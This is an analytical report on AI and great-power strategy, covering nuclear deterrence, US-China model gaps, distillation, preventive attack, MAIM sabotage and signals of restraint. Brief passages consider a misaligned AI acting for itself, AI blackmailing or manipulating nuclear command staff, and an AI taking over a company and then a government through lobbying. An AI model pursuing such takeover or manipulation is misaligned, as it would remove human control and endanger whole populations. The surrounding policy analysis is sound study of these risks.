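A state that could not destroy all its rival's missiles before launch might try to shoot them down. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories that built thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Interceptors have usually cost more than the missiles they are meant to stop, but a country that produced nearly everything in the world might be able to afford them.

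Fearon thinks the physical and engineering obstacles to a perfect defence are even greater than those to a perfect first strike. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel with decoys, and nobody can test a national defence system against a real attack. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered another way. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and Fearon suggests it chose to do so partly because of worries about American missile defence.

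Missile defence would be most useful in combination with a first strike. In the example with 100 targets and a success rate of 99 per cent, suppose that each target is a missile with one warhead and that defences stop 90 per cent of the surviving warheads. The chance that at least one warhead gets through falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. But if the only survivor were a submarine with 100 warheads, ten would get through on average. So a combined attack might defeat a country that kept few warheads at each target, but it would still be a terrible gamble against one with well-armed submarines.

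An attacker could try to keep launch orders from reaching nuclear forces instead of destroying their weapons. AI might find ways into command networks that human hackers had missed. Fearon replies that states already largely isolate these networks and could isolate them further. The disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered.

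Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could quickly identify the people in a chain of command and then brainwash or blackmail them. He adds that nuclear deterrence might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. It is more plausible that AI could help a spy agency deceive or recruit a few officers. But the attacker would have to influence enough officers to prevent every launch, and any officer who reported the approach could expose the plan.

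An attack on a command system could also trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation after such an attack. Accounts differ on how it worked, but most say that if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

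Such arrangements make an accidental war more likely. Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are more confident that they can retaliate. He considers specific uses of AI, not AGI, and says there is not yet enough evidence to test the claim. If he is right, a country that merely appeared close to defeating its rivals' deterrents could increase the danger of nuclear war, even if it never intended to attack.

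### Coercion without disarmament

A dominant power might try to get its way without overcoming the deterrent. It could cut a rival off from trade and new technology, launch cyberattacks on its power grid and banks, or turn its people against their government. Fearon replies that the rival could answer such threats by raising the risk of nuclear war on any matter important enough to it.

This reply is weaker when the pressure is slow. A threat to start a nuclear war over an export ban is hard to believe, because the country that carried it out would probably be destroyed. The UN has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006, and North Korea has neither used its nuclear weapons in response nor given them up. A country that outgrew the rest of the world, as Tom Davidson imagines, could perhaps put similar pressure on larger rivals, leaving them relatively poor but still armed. That might be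 enough to win most trade disputes, but not to guarantee inspectors access to every laboratory.

Persuasion would be a more powerful tool if AI became good enough at it. Fearon writes that an AI able to make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted would have a "God-like power". He considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. A bitterly divided country might be easier to bully, but its missiles would still work, and its government might have less secure control over them.

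### Can anyone set limits on superintelligence?

Much of the disagreement comes from different ways of reasoning about a technology that does not yet exist. Fearon compares some arguments about AGI to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. Whenever someone proposes a defence, someone else imagines an AI that can defeat it. If people may assume any ability that the laws of physics allow, Fearon argues, they can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with them.

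Fearon finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. It could not know which of two plans a general had chosen by a private coin toss before the order went out. It could never collect enough information to make exact predictions about distant events with many interacting causes, such as whether two countries will go to war in a particular year. And if it designed a brilliant weapon, people or robots would still have to build factories, train with the weapon and settle thousands of practical questions.

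Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. People could not have imagined viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

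The limits Fearon proposes are real, but he says himself that they are not tight, and they leave many possibilities open. For example, an attacker does not have to predict where a submarine will be next month if it can see where the submarine is now. The comparison with gorillas counts against every confident claim about superintelligence, including the claim that a government could use one to dominate the world. It is a good reason to be uncertain whether deterrence will survive, but it does not show that deterrence is likely to fail.

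How much this uncertainty matters depends on who is making the decision. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence has good reason to prepare for abilities nobody has thought of, for instance by spreading its nuclear forces among more kinds of weapon. But to try to disarm Russia or China, a government would need much more than the possibility that its AI could find a way to do it. Lalwani imagines officials telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to risk American cities on that claim without being able to test it first.

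A misaligned AI acting for itself might not share this hesitation, if it could survive retaliation and did not care about the cities. Rendall and colleagues therefore think the more important question is whether humans would still be in control. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening things that leaders value, and nobody knows what such an AI would value.

### Countries without nuclear weapons

Most countries have no nuclear deterrent for a dominant power to overcome. Fearon expects AI to improve the targeting of ordinary weapons and the hacking of military systems, and thinks the first countries to use these advances may be able to seize territory from non-nuclear opponents. Drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon guesses that once both sides have advanced AI, defenders will benefit more, because attacking troops must expose themselves to cross open ground.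 A country that faced a much more advanced opponent without allies would not have this advantage.

Some of these countries have nuclear-armed allies. But an ally would have to risk its own cities to defend them, and a dominant power might doubt that the ally would do so. A threatened country would then have even more reason to build its own bomb, and Fearon warns that AGI might make building one easier.

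Even if the United States controlled every country without nuclear weapons, it would still be far from controlling the world. About two-fifths of humanity lives in the other eight nuclear-armed countries, mostly in India and China, and any of the eight could refuse to let inspectors in. Control over the non-nuclear countries would still be valuable for restricting AI, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which all have important roles in making advanced chips, have no nuclear weapons.

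Non-nuclear countries might also use AI to threaten the deterrents of their nuclear-armed neighbours. The Modern War Institute article gives the example of South Korea, which already has a strategy for attacking North Korea's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Better tracking would make that strategy more effective, especially since North Korea has far fewer places to hide its weapons than Russia or China. It might also make North Korea more likely to use those weapons early in a crisis, for fear of losing them.

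## Is anyone's lead large enough, and how soon could it be?

A state would probably need to be years ahead of its rivals to disarm a nuclear power or outgrow the rest of the world. In late 2026 the best American AI models were less than a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. Whether a lead of less than a year could ever be enough depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how quickly rivals can copy it, and how long it takes to turn better software into power over other countries.

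In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the policy researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and finding that nobody seemed to know.

### How far apart are the best models?

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the average, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

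The leading American laboratories are much closer to one another. Near the end of 2025, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 150. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the four-point gap between Google and Anthropic amounts to about three and a half months of progress. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain.

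News reports make the American lead over China seem less stable than it is. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the lead, after it beat the best American models at one skill, designing web pages and other things users see. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months.

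Percentages are even less reliable. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes a Stanford report saying that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. But on the index Tom's Hardware used in November, the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28 per cent below the best American model's 65. New models and a change in the index explain some of the difference, but a percentage also depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only 13 per cent below GPT-5, which came out nearly 14 months later.

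Even a gap in months can mean either how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if the leaders had just made a large jump, since followers could then match the leaders' scores of four months ago and still need seven months to reach today's. A leader planning to stop its rivals needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast the rivals will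 improve.

The gap between closed and open-weight models matters especially for controlling dangerous technology, because nobody can recall a model after the public has downloaded it. In July 2026, the British government institute AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and some simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-guarded targets.

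Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models at six to seven months in October. It also reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. So a dangerous ability may become available to everyone about half a year after it first appears in a closed model.

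That estimate could be too low. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private tests that developers cannot train for. A measured gap of four months might therefore be closer to eight. But private testers often run open models through outside companies, which may run them badly and so make the gap look larger than it is.

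| Comparison | Gap | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American laboratories | About 3½ months, late 2025 | Scores of released models | Unreleased models |
| American and Chinese models | 7 months on average; perhaps 9 in late 2026 | Scores on general tests | Industry, everyday use, military use |
| Closed and open-weight models | 4 months, May 2026 | Scores on general tests | Private tests, what people do with the models |
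| Closed and open-weight models, hacking only | 4–7 months in July 2026; 6–7 in October | Simulated attacks and related tasks | Other abilities, most real-world defences |
| American and Chinese computing power | About 16 to 1 | Computing power for AI | How efficiently developers use it |

### Computing power and copying

America's lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models. According to ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated from past trends that the computing lead alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. It attributed the smaller actual gap to distillation.

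Distillation means prompting one AI model and using its answers to train another (CNAS 2026). Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but Chinese companies have also done it on a large scale to American models without permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges to distill its models.

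People who study AI disagree about how much this distillation helped. The Institute for Progress put the gain at about six and a half months. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says distillation is useful but not the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the operations in Anthropic's report very mixed. American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning, which makes distillation harder. If Chinese companies fall much further behind over the next year or two, distillation probably mattered a great deal, although tighter controls on chips will make the result harder to interpret.

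If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. To be two years ahead through computing power alone, assuming no copying, the Americans would need about 170 times as much of it as the Chinese. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that extending a short lead to two years by buying more chips would be very expensive.

Chinese industry would struggle to close the gap in chips quickly. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's technology for linking chips so they can exchange data has less than half the capacity of Nvidia's, though Chinese hardware is catching up. China generates about twice as much electricity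 as the United States, but as Qian points out, electricity cannot replace missing chips.

### Why a short lead might be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that a lead of months could bring a decisive strategic advantage even if AI developed fairly gradually. He thought that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others in technology could probably have conquered them. If AI speeds up technological progress 10 to 100 times, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough.

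If progress ran at ten times today's pace, a developer four months ahead would have a lead worth 40 months of today's progress. Rivals could normally narrow such a lead by spying, hiring people or studying the leader's products. But Kokotajlo expected these methods to continue at roughly human speed, and a company can guard its secrets more easily than a whole economy can.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. That is fast now, but in seven months a leader moving ten times as fast would make progress that takes nearly six years today.

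Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone speeds up together, the follower covers the same distance sooner. How much a four-month lead is worth therefore depends on when the follower speeds up:

| When the follower reaches ten times today's pace | Lead, in today's progress | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position |
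|---|---|---|
| At the same moment as the leader, using shared ideas | 4 months | 12 days |
| Four months later, at the same stage of development | 40 months | 4 months |
| Never | 40 months after four months, and growing | More than three years |

Kokotajlo compares the middle case to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The top case is like a strong wind pushing both cars at the same time. He concluded that a lead in time shrinks dramatically when most progress comes from ideas everybody can use. Even so, he thought a single company with about 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. The 30 per cent figure is a guess, and he offers no calculation for it.

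A rival that stole the leader's model weights would gain years of progress at once, but it would still need chips to run the model. With a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a sixteenth as many copies, so its models would match the leader's in quality but could do far less work in total.

Factories and armies also take time to build. In the earlier example, a leader needed 13 months to make its AI safe and gain the power to stop a rival, so a leader only four months ahead would have to do this more than three times as fast. Forty months of progress would not help much if most of it still existed only on a computer when the rival caught up. The argument that a short lead could be enough is stronger for cyberattacks, which need little construction.

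### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Kokotajlo's argument requires progress to become many times faster, and the most likely cause would be AI systems doing AI research. Epoch AI has found one clear acceleration. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. But that rise has followed a straight line. If AI were making AI research faster and faster, one might expect the line to curve upwards.

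A straight line doesn't rule this out. Nobody knows whether a point at the top of the scale is harder to gain than one lower down. If it is, researchers may have had to work faster just to keep the line straight. Spending on chips has also risen enormously, which makes it hard to tell how much AI contributed.

The laboratories' own assessments in 2026 agree with the index. Their models were doing much of the coding, but the laboratories found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that they could attribute to AI. These findings are hard to check, but they are useful because the laboratories can see work that outsiders can't.

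The weak links that Jones describes in the wider economy could explain this. Suppose coding takes up 40 per cent of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project still takes 64 per cent as long as before, so research goes only about one and a half times as fast. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and AI that produces ideas more quickly may only lengthen the queue for the chips that run them.

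People are not good at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial no longer shows whether they save time, but it is still a reason to prefer measurements of the speed-up to people's own estimates.

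### When might it happen?

Forecasts of powerful AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. The group has since revised its dates more than once.

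Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of full automation of every occupation at 2116. These sound like nearly the same event, so the 69-year difference suggests that the answers are not very reliable. They also change quickly, as the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before.

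| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI can do the work of an AI researcher | Plausibly by 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI is better at coding than the best human programmers | March 2027 in the scenario |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence | Around the end of 2027 in the scenario |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
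| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

A decisive strategic advantage would also require the leader to be far enough ahead, so none of these dates is a forecast of one. Several countries might have superintelligence within months of one another without any of them gaining such an advantage.

Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead in AI and one in which China is close to the frontier. The company says the outcome depends on whether the United States tightens its controls on chips and stops distillation. Anthropic would benefit from both policies, since they would hold back its competitors. But the second scenario is roughly the present situation, so it is plausible even without a Chinese breakthrough.

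### Two powers for a long time?

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, expects the United States and China to go on competing without either winning. According to the subtitle of his Foreign Affairs article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, neither country can achieve "true tech dominance". He calls them the world's two AI superpowers and argues that they are taking different paths to leadership.

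Kahl and Jim Mitre also argue, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, that there are at least five races. These include the race to innovate, the races to bring AI into the armed forces and into the economy, and the race to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country could win the race to innovate and lose the others, and test scores measure little except that race. China makes well over a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, more than the United States, and would have an advantage if success depended on making millions of drones or robots.

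The writer Dan Wang is also sceptical. In a passage that the Lowy Institute quotes, he says he doubts the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but not AI itself, and sees no race with a clear end point. He thinks China might do better than the United States once computing power is no longer the main constraint.

The record so far fits Kahl's view. In about three years of measurements, the Americans have kept their lead but have not extended it to several years. But three years is a short time, and AI had not yet greatly accelerated AI research during that period. If the leader alone began to progress ten times as fast, past gaps would be a poor guide to future ones. A forecast of lasting competition therefore assumes that the leader will not speed up this way, or that the follower will speed up soon afterwards.

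### Who would hold the lead?

The figures for the United States and China obscure the fact that the leading American models belong to several companies, not to the government. Each company is only a few months ahead of the next. A company that wanted to use its AI to stop unsafe projects would have to deal with its American rivals before its Chinese ones. It would also be subject to a government that has an army and courts and could cut off its electricity.

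The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Kokotajlo that a major country might well pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not expect a company to do so. Kokotajlo replies in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he imagines a company taking over the American government rather than fighting it, with the help of AI that is very good at lobbying and political campaigning. Usually, the AI would have taken over the company first. On this view, the gap between companies and states matters less than how easily a small group could gain control of a large one.

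The American government could combine the country's AI laboratories into one project, with their agreement or by law. This would pool their chips and researchers and end the race between them. It would not add much to the American lead over China in model quality, because that lead is already measured from the best American laboratory. If pooling doubled that laboratory's computing power, the earlier estimate suggests a gain of about three months. The combined project would also be a more valuable target for spies.

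An alliance that included Taiwan and the Netherlands would control more of the chip supply than the United States does alone, and could keep a rival short of chips for longer. Each member would want a share of the technology in return, which would create more places it could leak from. Members might also prefer to build their own. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* expects middle powers and technology companies to try to develop AI systems outside the great-power rivalry.

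## Would rivals attack, sabotage or make a deal as one power pulled ahead?

A country that pulled ahead in AI would need time to turn its lead into power over others, and its rivals could use that time to stop it. They might attack its data centres, threaten to attack them, or offer to hold back if the leader did too. Their choice would depend largely on what they expected the leader to do once nobody could resist it. The leader could promise to leave them alone, but they would have little reason to believe it.

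### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two governments should in principle be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but no higher authority can hold it to that promise. Its declining rival may therefore fight now, while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) shows that this can happen even if neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or aims.

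Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for five years. In the first year they are equally strong, so each would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war for the whole prize. From the second year on, the rising state would have a 90 per cent chance of winning. Each side would lose 50 from the fighting, whenever the war happens.

| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
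| Equal shares for five years | 250 | 250 |
| War in the first year | 200 | 200 |
| Peace, with the most the rising state can be trusted to give | 190 | 310 |

Both states prefer equal shares to war. But after the first year, the rising state could expect 310 from fighting over the remaining 400 and only 200 from sharing it equally, so it would break the agreement. That leaves the declining state able to count on at most 90 of the 400. Even if the rising state handed over the whole 100 in the first year, the declining state would end up with at most 190, which is less than the 200 it expects from an immediate war.

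Small changes to these assumptions make a settlement possible. If each side lost 60 by going to war, the declining state would get 190 by fighting at once and could get 200 from peace. A settlement is also possible if the decline is uncertain. With a 20 per cent chance that the two states would stay equally strong and share the later years equally, the declining state could get 212 on average from peace, so it would do better to wait.

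Superintelligence might shift power almost entirely to one side, which makes war more likely. But nuclear powers also have a reason to avoid war, since it could do far more harm than any prize is worth. We can't determine from the logic of the commitment problem which effect would be stronger.

### Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the outcome a rival would fear most "trampling", meaning that the leader uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten the rival's survival as a country. A government that expected to be trampled might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI would feel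 similarly desperate.

The leader need not be planning this, or even be capable of it. Even if Fearon is right that AI cannot defeat a well-prepared nuclear deterrent, a rival might attack because it believed otherwise. A rival might also blame a government for what a company was doing. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers, in reacting to the Go-playing program AlphaGo from Google's DeepMind, consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

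In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it did so in a war that had already begun. At least one American policy analyst has advised the US government to consider striking Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first.

There are also good reasons to expect restraint. Mueller points out that a state with a motive to attack will do so only if deterrence also fails. States have often hated and feared one another, but wars between them have been rare, especially in the past 80 years. Leaders usually avoid risks they know are large.

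Instead of attacking, Mueller suggests, China could let American companies do the expensive research, copy the results, and then try to make better use of them. Bombing the laboratories would destroy the work it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. These reasons not to attack would be much weaker if American progress seemed about to become too fast for copying to work.

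Researchers disagree widely about the danger. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high extreme and the view of Zachary Burdette and his RAND colleagues at the low extreme. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarised their answer on whether the race will make war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

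If so, people who warn governments about superintelligence face a dilemma. Leaders will not cooperate to avoid a danger they have never heard of, but if they become convinced that the winner will rule the world, they have a reason to attack. Mueller advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. He adds that this will be hard, because companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it, and the public hears far more from them than from the government.

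A small or secret attack is more likely than a large war. Everyone would know who had launched an air raid on the United States, but a cyberattack might be hard to trace, and a country that expects to stay anonymous is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. A state that is losing the race might even welcome retaliation in kind, since it has less to lose if both AI programmes suffer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

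Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. If either great power tried to build superintelligence alone, the other would disable the project, so neither would try. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They think the major powers are already in roughly this position and that governments should make it more stable.

Under MAIM, a state threatens preventive action to stop a rival from becoming too strong, before the rival has attacked anyone. This differs from mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, where a nuclear power threatens terrible punishment after an attack. MAIM's threat would work best if nobody ever had to carry it out.

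In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, he treats China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
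| Beijing expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to end Communist Party rule or China's standing as a great power | 70% | Chinese spies could probably follow American progress | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| Chinese sabotage then sets American AI back by half a year or more | 60% | No earlier promise could bind an all-powerful United States | China may fear retaliation or hope to catch up |
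| Washington gives way | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China | Giving way might look weak, and work could move to protected sites |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. On the same figures, there is a 17 per cent chance that China's sabotage succeeds and Washington does not give way. An unresolved confrontation between two nuclear powers is therefore two-thirds as likely as the outcome MAIM is supposed to produce, though it would not necessarily mean a nuclear war. All these figures rest on Delaney's personal judgments.

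A six-month delay would nearly erase the average American lead of seven months, but it would not make either country stop. If the Americans resumed work, the race would be closer than before and probably more dangerous.

Critics doubt that the threat is credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an article by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM can answer that a state need not destroy every target at once. It could begin with cyberattacks and go further only if its rival continued. But each step would give the rival a reason to retaliate, and neither side could be sure how far the other would go.

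Timing an attack would also require knowing how close a rival was to superintelligence, and the RAND article doubts that spying would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. Delaney is more optimistic about spying, but notes that a saboteur might find out too late if progress were very fast. With slow progress, the leader might never become dominant, so sabotage would be unnecessary. MAIM is most plausible when the decisive period lasts months or a few years.

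Rivals also have no clear threshold for acting. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but the automation of AI research is gradual. A leader could add computing power a little at a time and never take a step that seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too, since a leader that does not know where the limit lies may stay well short of it. This is true of a cautious leader, but one that believed it was a few months from safety might hurry instead.

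MAIM also requires data centres to stay vulnerable, while most other advice about AI security is to protect them. Leaving systems open enough for a rival to watch and disable them may make the models easier to steal. Mueller adds that the American AI industry is so large and has so many spare parts that it would be difficult to make reliably vulnerable, even if its private owners agreed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the industry more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could avoid disaster whoever led the race.

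Even if MAIM worked, it would do only part of what a hegemon could do. It might keep two great powers from racing, but neither would police terrorists or reckless companies in other countries unless the two powers also agreed to do that together.

### Could the leader prove its restraint?

The leader could try to solve the commitment problem by convincing its rivals that it would never use its lead against them. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint. They propose it as a way for the United States to protect itself, since even a war it won would be extremely damaging. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

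They describe two reasons to doubt US assurances of restraint. In the power shift problem, a penalty that would restrain the United States today might not deter it once it dominated the world. In the type shift problem, its intentions might change, either because new people came to power or because the same people found domination more tempting once they could achieve it. A president who will leave office in two years can offer little assurance about what the next one will do.

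A state can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest examine four ways to do so.

| Kind of signal | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The state makes a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | The state pays a price now, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay it too |
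| Instalment costs | The state pays over time, whatever it does | The same |
| Reducible costs | The state gives up something that it recovers only by behaving well | The loss has to outweigh the gains from domination |

A state can't prove its restraint to a rival by accepting a sunk cost, and trying to can even suggest aggression. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to a restrained state and 150 to an aggressive one, which would later gain an empire as well. The aggressive state would accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so the rival can't tell from a cost below 50 which of them it faces. Only the aggressive state would accept a cost between 50 and 150.

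Reducible costs, which a state recovers if it keeps its promise, work better because they change what the state has to gain. For example, the United States might put assets in escrow and lose them if it dominated another country. But a deposit of 100 would not stop an aggressive government that valued domination at 1,000. The holder would also have to keep the deposit out of the depositor's reach, even after the depositor had become far stronger than the holder.

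A more ambitious approach is to make it impossible for the United States to trample on other countries. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The United States could try to build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to use them even when the government asked. A modest first step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their systems to behave.

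These guarantees have serious technical problems. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A harmless system might help design a dangerous successor, or make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help. To prevent this, developers would have to fix each system's principles so firmly that the system passed them on to its successor. Mistakes in those principles could then be very hard to correct.

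A perfect guarantee would also conflict with the plan to make the world safe through dominance, because a country that had made itself unable to coerce others could not stop them from building dangerous AI. The dominant country would need enough power to close an unsafe laboratory but not enough to overthrow the government protecting it, and its rivals would have to be able to tell that its power was limited in this way.

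Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against China. A rival with such doubts needs only enough reassurance to make waiting better than war, and it need only believe that American restraint will last until it catches up. Several weak measures together might reassure it enough, especially if regular diplomacy let it see whether American aims were changing.

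### When is stopping in a state's own interest?

If both sides stopped before either gained overwhelming power, neither would have to trust a dominant rival. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause for safety. If one state wins safely, it gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

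Pausing makes a state's AI completely safe. Racing improves its chance of winning but brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of experts. If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / r − 1

and if the rival races, when

C ≥ (1 − r)W(e^B − 1)q / r − 1

Here r is the risk from racing, 0.15, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B, which equals r/σ, measures how much racing helps, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight advantage usually decides the race.

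The formulas produce four "strategic worlds". In safe harmony, the only stable outcome is for both states to pause. In preemption, both race. In the world of trust, either outcome is stable, so each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In subversion, the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races to overtake it. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Preemption | Trust | Safe harmony |
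|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
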